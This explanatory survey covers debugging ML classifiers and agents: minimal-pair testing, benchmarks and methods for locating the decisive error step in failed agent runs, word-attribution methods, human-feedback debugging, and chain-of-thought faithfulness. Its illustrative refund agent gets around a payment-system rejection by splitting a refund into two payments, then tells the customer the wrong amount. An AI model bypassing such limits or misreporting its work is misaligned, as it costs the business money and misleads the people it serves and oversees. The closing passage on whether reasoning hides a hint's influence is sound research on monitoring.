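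Five people checked a sample of the results. They agreed with the automatic judge in every case and considered 93.6 percent of the reference answers correct. If the reference answers were wrong for 6.4 percent of the questions GPT-5.2 was asked, and it answered those questions correctly, about 22 percent of its recorded failures would actually be correct answers.

The choice of question writer raises a similar doubt. GPT-5.2 failed 32 percent of questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46 percent when Llama 3.3 70B did. The other three models in this comparison also failed more of Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues see the failures under both writers as a sign that the method is robust. But Llama is the weaker model and may have written more faulty questions or reference answers, which would also raise the apparent failure rate.

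For the five models where Huang and colleagues report this figure, 32 to 51 percent of failures didn't fit into any group. People rated the group descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness on average, but they judged them against failures ProbeLLM had already collected. A description still needs testing on new questions, preferably with minimal pairs.

### When the test is at fault

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would ask it, and a person might reasonably assume the "not" was a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked their questions for grammar and ambiguity, but some of the repeated answers may still be due more to the odd wording than to a general difficulty with negation. Sentences made from templates can cause the same problem.

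The remedy is to repeat the test on natural text. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses 350 short, machine-written pairs in each of four languages as a controlled test. It then uses a second set, made by adding negations to sentences from an existing translation benchmark, to check whether the results carry over. It also helps to have people take the test, as Gardner and colleagues did. If people also do much worse on the edited items, those items are probably strange or unclear.

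A more common problem is that an edit changes two things. Cho and colleagues examined 967 apparent failures by hand and judged only 62 percent to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. In one invariance test, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is barely readable. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't remove a pattern from a text while keeping every other property fixed. They also often removed several patterns at once, so the effect they measured is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

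One safeguard is to make the intended change in several ways, such as "has not arrived", "never arrived" and "has yet to arrive". Another is to make the unintended change by itself. For example, "My parcel has now arrived" is one word longer than "My parcel has arrived", as is "My parcel has not arrived", but adding "now" should not change the answer.

The expected answer can also be wrong. "I'm not unhappy with the service" might be faint praise or the start of a complaint. Two people should label every message without knowing which answer the writer intended, and the company should drop the pairs on which they disagree. An audit of 100 of Ravuru and Srivastava's edits found that 94 had kept the right label. If 6 of the company's 100 negation pairs were faulty, and the classifier was right to keep its answer in all 6, there would still be 34 failures in 94 valid pairs, or 36 percent, and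 the conclusion would be the same.

A model may do well on a public test only because it has already seen the examples or others built from the same templates. HANS appeared in 2019 and CheckList in 2020, so newer models may well have trained on their examples. McCoy and colleagues showed that adding similar examples to the training data made models' failures on HANS less severe. Newly written examples that stay private avoid this problem. If the company plans to train on some of its pairs, it should test on others with different wording and vocabulary.

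Even a new test can contain a shortcut. *JustLogic* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. In the uncertain items, the statement's content never appears in the paragraph. A simple rule based on this and on the wording of negations scores 71.8 percent without any reasoning. Scoring the models again on items where the rule can't help corrected for this, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because the shortcut had mostly inflated the weaker models' scores.

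The company could easily make the same mistake. If every negated message in its pairs were a complaint, a classifier that labelled any message containing a word like "not" as a complaint would get them all right. In half the pairs, the negated message should be the one that isn't a complaint, as in "There is a problem with my order" and "There is no problem with my order".

One pattern of failure may fit several causes, and this is the hardest problem to remove. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that, unlike a failing software test, a failed invariance or directional test doesn't lead to a particular place in the code.

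BERT's near-zero scores on HANS, for example, fit the word-matching shortcut, but BERT didn't always follow it. It was right on 39 percent of the misleading pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues also considered whether the design of the models or the training data caused the failures. A model that used grammatical trees did better than two others on some of the misleading pairs after training on the same data, so the data must have contained some useful information. But earlier work had found that BERT could handle a grammatical task that requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failures were largely due to too few counterexamples in training.

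To decide between possible causes, it helps to test a case where they would lead to different results. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have been enough. Yoon and colleagues compared questions where the answer a model favoured was the one to avoid with questions where it wasn't. The "intact" and "broken" pairs serve the same purpose for the complaints classifier.

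## Finding the first wrong step in a long answer or agent run

A long solution or agent run can contain dozens of steps, and someone debugging it has to find the step with the first mistake that mattered.

### Three candidates for one mistake

Suppose the company with the complaints classifier also has an agent that handles refunds. A customer returns a kettle, and the run goes as follows.

1. The agent notes that the customer is returning a toaster.
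2. It looks up the order by number and finds a kettle with a list price of £40, for which the customer paid £30 after a discount.
3. It records £40 as the amount to refund.
4. It requests a refund of £40. The payment system rejects this because the customer paid less.
5. It splits the refund into two payments of £20, which go through.
6. It tells the customer that £40 is on its way.

The first mistake, the toaster in step 1, does no harm because the agent looks the order up by number. The most visible mistake is in step 5, where the agent bypasses a limit that was there for a good reason. The decisive error is in step 3, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

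The counterfactual test for this keeps everything before a step, puts a corrected version in its place and lets the agent redo the rest. If s₁ to s_T are the steps, s′ₜ is the corrected version of step t and f is the outcome of the continued run, the decisive error is

t* = min { t : f(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, s′ₜ) = success }

Step 5 may also qualify, since an agent that reread the order after the rejection would have refunded £30. Under the definition, step 3 takes precedence only because it comes earlier.

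This test is hard to apply because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the agent copies the wrong price in 60 percent of runs, and succeeds in 95 percent of runs with the right price and 10 percent with the wrong one. If an engineer corrects the toaster in step 1 and reruns the rest, the run succeeds 44 percent of the time, and a single lucky success would make the toaster look like the decisive error. Restarting from an early point produced misleading results in the same way in one of the retrieval diagnostics described earlier.

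The remedy is to rerun with the original step left in as well, and compare:

effect of step t = P(success | s′ₜ) − P(success | sₜ)

For step 1, both probabilities are 44 percent, so the effect is zero. For step 3, the effect is 95 − 10, or 85 percentage points. A handful of reruns is enough to detect an effect that large, but reliably detecting a correction that raised success from 44 to 60 percent would take about 150 reruns of each kind.

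Some runs can't be repeated. Oh, Li and colleagues point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) that an agent may send an email or delete a file, which rules out going back and retrying. In the example, step 5 paid out real money. Even when a rerun is possible, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that testing frameworks offer little help with replaying the random parts of a run.

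Whoever writes the correction must also include only what that step should contain. If an engineer replaced the toaster note with "the customer is returning a kettle and is owed £30", step 1 would look decisive because the new note also gives the refund amount.

### Checking written reasoning

The earliest benchmarks avoided these difficulties by using written reasoning, which has no outside environment. BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) contains step-by-step answers to puzzles such as sorting words, with the first mistake marked. GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, found it only about half the time. ProcessBench (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the earliest error or found none. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

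The task in these benchmarks is to find the first mistake, whether or not it was decisive. In a calculation where every line uses the one before, the first mistake is usually also the decisive one.

A more recent test, AFTraj, mixes mathematics with coding and agent tasks. A model reads a failed run one turn at a time and must flag the first faulty turn when it reaches it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, report that DeepSeek V4 Pro did this correctly for 60.7 percent of 163 failures and GPT-4.1 for 50.3 percent. In all these tests the model judges only the text, which may not reflect what produced the answer.

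### Who&When and its three strategies

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has become the standard test for locating errors in agent runs. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on general research questions. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and these runs average 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-designed team and average 29 steps. Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

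The benchmark came with three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole run and names the step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads the run in order and decides after each step whether the error has just occurred.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the run contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The all-at-once method takes a single question, but the model has to consider the entire run together. The step-by-step method can stop at a false alarm before it reaches the error. If the model wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, it has only about an even chance of reaching an error at step 15. Binary search takes about five questions for 29 steps, but it can't recover from a wrong choice. If each choice is right 80 percent of the time, all five are right only 33 percent of the time.

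None of the three methods is reliably best. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran them with several models, without telling the models the correct final answer. With GPT-4o, binary search was the best of the three on the short runs, at 22 percent, and the worst on the long ones, at 5 percent. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, binary search was the worst on the short runs, at 3 percent.

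### What models answer and what probes find

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on Who&When in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs, naming the right step in 52 percent of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, with 39 percent.

Models named the right agent more often than the right step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67 percent of the short runs and 82 percent of the long ones. Naming the agent is easier because a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. It is also less useful, because if the agent that made the error took 12 of the 29 steps, there are still 12 steps to check.

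The percentages come from very few runs. They are all multiples of 1/63 for the short runs and 1/28 for the long ones, so the two best results are almost certainly 33 of 63 and 11 of 28. Their 95 percent intervals are 40 to 64 percent and 24 to 58 percent. In the long runs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each found one fewer error than Opus 4.8, a difference too small to show which model is better.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They gave each run to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to distinguish the labelled step from the others. The probe scores each step of a new run and picks the one with the highest score.

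| Step accuracy of the seven small models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting strategies | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

For Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48 percent of the short runs, while the model's best answers were right on 14 percent. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The comparison favours the probe, though, because it trained on labelled runs and the prompted model did not. A probe can learn what labelled steps in this benchmark tend to look like even if the model's activations don't encode where the run went wrong. The researchers also trained a separate probe at each of two points in every layer, and they don't say how they chose the one they report. If they picked the one that did best on the test runs, the figures are too high, and with only 28 runs they could be much too high.

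A second experiment supports their interpretation better. Within each layer, *attention heads* fetch information from earlier tokens. Zheng and colleagues found heads that tended to attend to the labelled step, used a vote among them to choose a step, and strengthened the corresponding answer in the heads that most influence the output. With this change, which they call grafting, all seven models beat their own best prompted results on both kinds of run. Qwen 7B rose from 14 to 30 percent on the short runs. The choice of heads still relied on labelled training runs, but the signal came from the model's own attention. Neither probes nor grafting on small models matched the best answers from the large ones.

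### Searching along dependencies: FALAT

A model that reads a failed run tends to identify a late step as the cause, because the consequences of an error are often easier to notice than the error itself. FALAT (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that inherited it. A language model carries out each of the method's four stages.

FALAT first has a model write down how the task should go. Its input includes the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. FALAT also summarises the run at two levels of detail and keeps the raw log as a third. It then marks suspicious steps, such as steps that conflict with the expected course or steps where the agent ignored an error message.

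Second, the model labels the relation between each pair of suspicious steps. A later step may follow from an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it, or introduce a new error. A step may also be a dead end, whose output no later step uses. In the kettle example, the toaster note is a dead end, so FALAT would drop it. The rejected request in step 4 follows from step 3, so FALAT would attribute the error to step 3 instead.

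Third, FALAT ranks the remaining steps and keeps the top three. It then checks whether each step itself introduced the error and whether correcting that step would have led to the right answer. It picks the earliest step that meets both conditions.

Finally, it compares this step with the two before and the two after. The model has to argue for and against each step, which is meant to stop it from defending its first choice.

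With the best model for each set of runs, FALAT found the exact step in 46.0 percent of the short Who&When runs and 29.1 percent of the long ones. An earlier method, CHIEF, reached at most 37.3 and 17.0 percent with the same models. Removing the summaries from FALAT lowered accuracy the most, from 42.0 to 31.7 percent on the short runs with GPT-5.4 Mini. Removing the expected course of the task lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the short runs but did not lower it on the long ones.

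Rafi and colleagues argue that a guess near the error is often good enough, and on the long runs FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step up to 53 percent of the time. But five steps either way is a window of 11 steps, and in a run of 29 steps, a random guess would fall that close to a randomly placed error about 34 percent of the time.

A larger weakness is that FALAT never reruns anything to test whether a correction would have made the run succeed. Instead, it asks a language model to predict what would have happened. It also processes long runs in separate windows, so it can miss a link between distant steps.

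### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Having an expert find the wrong step in a failed run takes much more work than recording that the run failed. SOAP, the method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error.

It starts by having an open model read every step and averaging the activations over the step's tokens, which gives one vector v per step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in these vectors describe ordinary behaviour. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds these patterns as a series of directions, ordered by how much of the data each accounts for. SOAP uses a band C of them and gives each step the score

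S = 1 / (q + ε)

where q is the average squared length of v along the directions in C, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual patterns poorly has a small q and so a high score.

On its own, this score would often pick a late symptom. SOAP therefore passes some of the evidence back. It measures how much attention the model pays to step i when it reads a later step t, as a share w of the attention that step t gives to all earlier steps under consideration. The final score of step i is

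S(i) + γ × B(i)

where B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by w, and γ is a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose steps 3, 4 and 5 of the kettle run score 3.5, 2 and 4, and the other steps score 1. Step 5 has the highest score. But if steps 4 and 5 draw equally on step 3, and step 6 doesn't draw on it, then B(3) is 3. With γ at 1, step 3's total is 3.5 + 3 = 6.5. Step 5's total is only 4 + 1 = 5, because step 6 is the only step after it.

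With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 48 percent of the short Who&When runs and 34 percent of the long ones. The best prompting method with the same model found it in 40 and 22 percent. SOAP's advantage was smaller on some other benchmarks, and on one set of long runs a prompting method with GPT-4o scored 28 percent to SOAP's 23 percent.

SOAP does use some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose the layer, the band of directions, the attention layers and γ. For the long Who&When runs, they chose these four settings using about 12 labelled runs.

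| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Runs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | about 63 and 29 |
| Best prompted model in Zheng and colleagues' test | 52.4% | 39.3% | 63 and 28 |
| Best probe on a small model | 47.6% | 28.6% | 63 and 28 |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | 126 and 58 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | about 63 and 29 |

The tests used different parts of Who&When, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues averaged their results over three random splits, so the table can't be used to rank the last four methods. In these tests, simply asking a strong recent model worked about as well as using the elaborate methods with weaker ones. It isn't known how much FALAT would improve the stronger model's results.

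### When the error is easy to recognise: RecordRoute

Larger benchmarks avoid human labels by planting the errors. The pipeline behind *Who&When Pro* exactly replays a successful run up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only the cases where success turns into failure. This reverses the counterfactual test and almost guarantees that the injected step is decisive. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, 6,257 of which consist of text.

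In November 2026, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported finding the exact step in 90.9 percent of these text runs with a simple method. The method represents each step by its words and short strings of characters, giving more weight to rare ones. In training, it pairs a step labelled as the error with another step from the same run, subtracts one set of features from the other, and learns which differences point to the error. Whatever the two steps share, such as the topic, cancels out. On a new run, it scores each step separately and picks the highest, which takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor.

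RecordRoute did far worse on failures that agents had produced by themselves, even after training on each benchmark. It found the wrong step in 27.1 percent of 218 runs from the TraceElephant benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with no training on the task, found it in 23.9 percent, or seven fewer runs. On the 126 short Who&When runs, RecordRoute reached 37.5 percent.

Xu and Gao's audit suggests why planted errors are so much easier to find. They trained a classifier that reads the reasoning of only one step at a time. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system in *Who&When Pro* and in 95 percent of 3,276 runs of another. These runs make up over half of the text runs. Such a classifier can't detect a contradiction between steps, such as an agent declaring a book ready to be put away after an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there. So the planted steps must be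 recognisable on their own. They may state the mistake plainly, or the instruction that produced them may have left traces in the wording. The audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The first of the two systems had an even simpler cue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore nearly always right. Two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7 percent, while GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8 percent. Xu and Gao then replaced the missing reasoning after the error with plausible reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

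The results on AFTraj support the same conclusion. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 66 percent of the planted errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. Some of the difference between planted and natural errors may be due to subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted.

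Some of what RecordRoute learned carries over to new agent systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on systems it had not trained on, its average score across systems was 55 percent, compared with 29 percent for always choosing the last step. But when all runs were pooled, both scored 49 percent. A team that wants to use a trained locator on its own agent should therefore first test it on natural failures from that agent.

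RecordRoute, which counts words and characters, scored 37.5 percent on the short Who&When runs, and the weakest linear probes scored 36.5 percent on runs of the same kind. A probe that does only about as well as these counts isn't strong evidence that the model has understood the failure.

### Whether there is always one decisive step

All these scores rest on the assumptions that the label is right and that there is only one right label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on both. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 percent were marked by all three, 28 percent by two, and 56 percent by only one.

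The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. Rerunning the agent with a web search first can show whether that would have led to the right answer, but not whether starting from code was a mistake.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive errors, since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and didn't have to pick the earliest one that mattered. Other benchmarks hide disagreement. For TraceElephant, three annotators discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). Each run therefore has one label, but three other people might have chosen a different one.

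People agree much better on the general kind of cause. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories and reached a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and found that 12 had failed for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. A method that always names a step would have wrongly blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

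In other cases, correcting one step isn't enough. Suppose the refund agent also reliably sends the money to the wrong card. The run still fails if only the amount or only the card is corrected, so neither step meets the definition. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining a *decisive step set*, the smallest set of steps that would make the run succeed if they were all corrected. In this example, the set contains both steps. They nevertheless tested FALAT on single steps, because Who&When labels a single step in each run.

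Sometimes correcting either of two steps would have been enough, as with steps 3 and 5 of the kettle run. Choosing the earlier one is a convention, and not always the most useful choice. The company might do better to fix step 5, because making the agent stop when the payment system rejects a refund would also protect against many other errors in the amount.

Because the experts disagreed, In and colleagues scored models against a ranking of steps by how many experts had marked them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. They conclude that models are better at this task than single-label benchmarks suggest. That is partly true, but their score also gives credit for steps that only one expert marked, which is an easier task than finding the decisive error.

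In their study, asking three models from different families once each gave better rankings than asking any one of them three times. A shortlist is also more dependable than a single answer. RecordRoute ranked the labelled step in its top three in 78 percent of the short Who&When runs, about twice as often as it ranked that step first. An engineer can then correct each of the three steps in turn, rerun the agent, and compare the result with a run that keeps the original step. DoVer, a method that Xu and Gao mention, automatically edits the blamed step and reruns the agent.

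## Finding which words of the input drove a wrong answer

Attribution methods score each word of the input to find which ones led to an error. People use them after finding the step that went wrong, or when the model produced only a single label. Suppose the complaints classifier labels the message "Thanks, broken again, cheers" as "other", with a probability of 0.9.

### Three ways to score a word

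The simplest method is *deletion*. A program removes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of "other" falls. This needs one run per word and no access to the weights. But the shortened message may be unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall only for that reason. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) make this point about altered pictures in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

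LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of words. It creates many variants of the message, perhaps 5,000, and gets the classifier's probability f(z) for each variant z. It then fits a simple model g, which adds up one weight for every word still present, by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original message, so g only has to approximate the classifier near that message. The weights of g are the words' scores, and LIME usually keeps only a few words so that a person can read the result.

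The third method uses gradients. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but the same calculation can show how fast the output changes with each number in a word's embedding. To turn these hundreds of numbers into one score per word, a program can take the length of the gradient vector, or multiply the gradient by the embedding element by element and add up the products, which is known as "gradient times input".

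Gradients fail when the output has levelled off. If a model is already certain, a small change to any word makes no difference, so every word scores close to zero. *Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The score for input number i is

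(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

where F is the model's output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in output between the baseline and the input.

### When two words are redundant

Suppose either polite word in the message is enough to mislead the classifier. Let t be 1 if "Thanks" is present and 0 if not, let c be the same for "cheers", and let the probability of "other" be 0.1 + 0.8 × min(1, t + c). The methods then give these scores:

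| Method | "Thanks" | "cheers" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with all variants weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deletion gives each polite word a score of 0 because the other one keeps the probability at 0.9. The plain gradient is also 0 because t + c is 2, well past the point where the output levels off. Integrated gradients starts from an input with neither word and gives each word 0.4, half of the rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

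LIME also includes variants with both words removed. Its best linear fit predicts 0.3 with no polite word, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both, while the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Each prediction is off by 0.2, and 1.1 isn't a possible probability. The scores also depend on π. If each missing word halves a variant's weight, both scores fall from 0.4 to 0.27.

None of these methods is wrong. Changing either word alone would not have prevented the failure, so neither is a cause in the sense used so far, and the deletion scores correctly reflect this. But an engineer who looked only at those scores would conclude that politeness had nothing to do with the error. Deleting both words at once would show a drop of 0.8.

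Methods that do share out credit can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Another method, which averages over the possible orders of changing the inputs, gives each half. The researchers concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

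### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Nobody knows the correct importance score for each word in real text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a sentence from a film review in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word and two others give it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts in the training data.

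They took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and added examples whose label depended entirely on made-up tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined it. On a test set built on the shortcut, classifiers trained on this data got at least 99.7 percent right and classifiers trained on the original data got 50 percent, so the planted tokens must have driven the answers of the classifiers trained on them.

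The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short film review sentences. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one token / token in context / ordered pair | LSTM: one token / token in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
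| Integrated gradients, placeholder as baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

Using the length of the gradient worked nearly perfectly for BERT, but typically found only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered BERT's results to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets. Since the best method for one network can be poor for another, a team would do well to plant a shortcut in a copy of its own classifier and see which method finds it.

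This is still a fairly easy test, because the tokens were unlike ordinary words, every test example contained them, and the researchers knew what to look for.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on several kinds of bug. They used images, so the results may not carry over fully to text. An attribution method for images maps the important pixels. The researchers compared these maps using an index on which identical maps score 1.

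For the classifier that had learned to tell birds from dogs by the background, every method put weight on the background, and the maps had similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 to the map expected from such a model. The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, the maps for the affected pictures looked much as they did with correct labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

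Some methods were also insensitive to damaged weights. When the researchers reset the upper layers of a trained network, several methods still produced nearly the same maps, so the maps can't have depended on what those layers had learned. The maps also changed little when the inputs were unfamiliar to the model. Pictures of clothing gave similar-looking maps whether the model had trained on clothing or on something else.

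The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Some testers still recommended the model that relied on backgrounds. The testers rejected the model trained on mislabelled data more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

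In all these tests, the researchers knew the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know it. They trained image models, including one that estimated age from X-rays of hands, to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding one of these signals switched its answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85 percent of the time.

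When a picture contained the tag, the faulty model's maps usually highlighted it, but sound models' maps often did too. On pictures of dogs, similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. A conspicuous object may get a high score whether or not the model relies on it, so a highlighted word also needs a follow-up test, preferably with minimal pairs.

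When pictures didn't contain the tag, the faulty and sound models' maps differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But an engineer normally has only one model, so there is no second map to compare, and a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it.

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people rate models, after warning some of them about possible spurious signals. Among people who weren't warned, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Among those who were warned, the median fell to 2 with only one kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named, so it can test for the hospital tag only if someone has already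 thought of it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Someone still has to notice the pattern and recognise it as a fault, which is easiest when the word is plainly irrelevant. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. But if the complaints classifier relied on "yesterday", a reader might easily think that reasonable.

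### Debugging with people in the loop: FIND

Some researchers also let people correct the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a loop in which people see an explanation and give feedback on it, and developers use the feedback to update the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes judging explanations in this setting by how much the model improves.

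*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) applied the loop to small text classifiers. Each classifier computed 30 features from a text, and its last layer combined them into an answer. For each feature, the program made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most, and ten online workers said which class the cloud fitted. If the majority didn't choose the class that the feature supported in the model, the program switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

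One classifier, which labelled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off about 11 of its 30 features, based on the workers' answers, reduced a measure of gender inequality in false positive rates from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negative rates from 0.338 to 0.149. Some remaining features mixed gender with occupation, as in "she supervises nursing students". When a single annotator switched off every feature with prominent gendered terms, the bias fell further, and the F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

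On abusive language, the same procedure increased gender bias. It switched off 12 features based on the workers' answers, but left on many that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The stricter rule switched off 18 features and reduced nearly all the measures of bias, but lowered F1 by 4 percent on the original dataset and 1 percent on another.

A third experiment used the posts about Christianity and atheism. About 14 features were switched off based on the workers' answers, many of which responded to the names of frequent posters. F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, so testing only on similar posts would have missed the improvement.

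Switching off features is harder in larger models. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and one feature can respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful.

### When feedback helps and when it harms

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey compares 15 studies of this kind. People understood explanations based on keywords or rules better than explanations based on similar training examples. More detail didn't always help. In one study, showing people all of a model's internals made them worse at spotting its flaws. People tend to correct the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest. Laypeople are also poor at adjusting numerical weights.

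Corrections to individual predictions can make a model worse overall even when each one looks sensible. The survey therefore recommends combining feedback from several people and letting them check it before it is used to update the model. It also warns that most experiments used obvious faults, such as stray punctuation, which simple data cleaning could have removed. When a model is already fairly good, feedback brings only small gains.

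Good feedback can have mixed results too. In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) present a tool that retrains a model with a penalty for word scores that differ from what people say they should be. They simulated the feedback from existing annotations. For a sentiment classifier, accuracy on a separate set of film reviews rose from 82.0 to as much as 94.5 percent. For a hate speech classifier, the feedback was to ignore group names such as "muslims". Accuracy on one outside dataset was 64.5 percent without feedback and between 59.3 and 67.9 percent with it, depending on the type of penalty and which examples received it.

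It is also unclear whether marking relevant words is a better use of annotators' time than labelling more examples. In earlier work cited in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022), annotators took twice as long when they also marked the relevant words. The survey found almost no studies that compared different ways of using such feedback.

### The model's own account of its reasons

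Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer.

To test whether a hint in the prompt affects a model's answer, researchers ask the same question with and without the hint. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions that influence. The hints in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, fake grading code and a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

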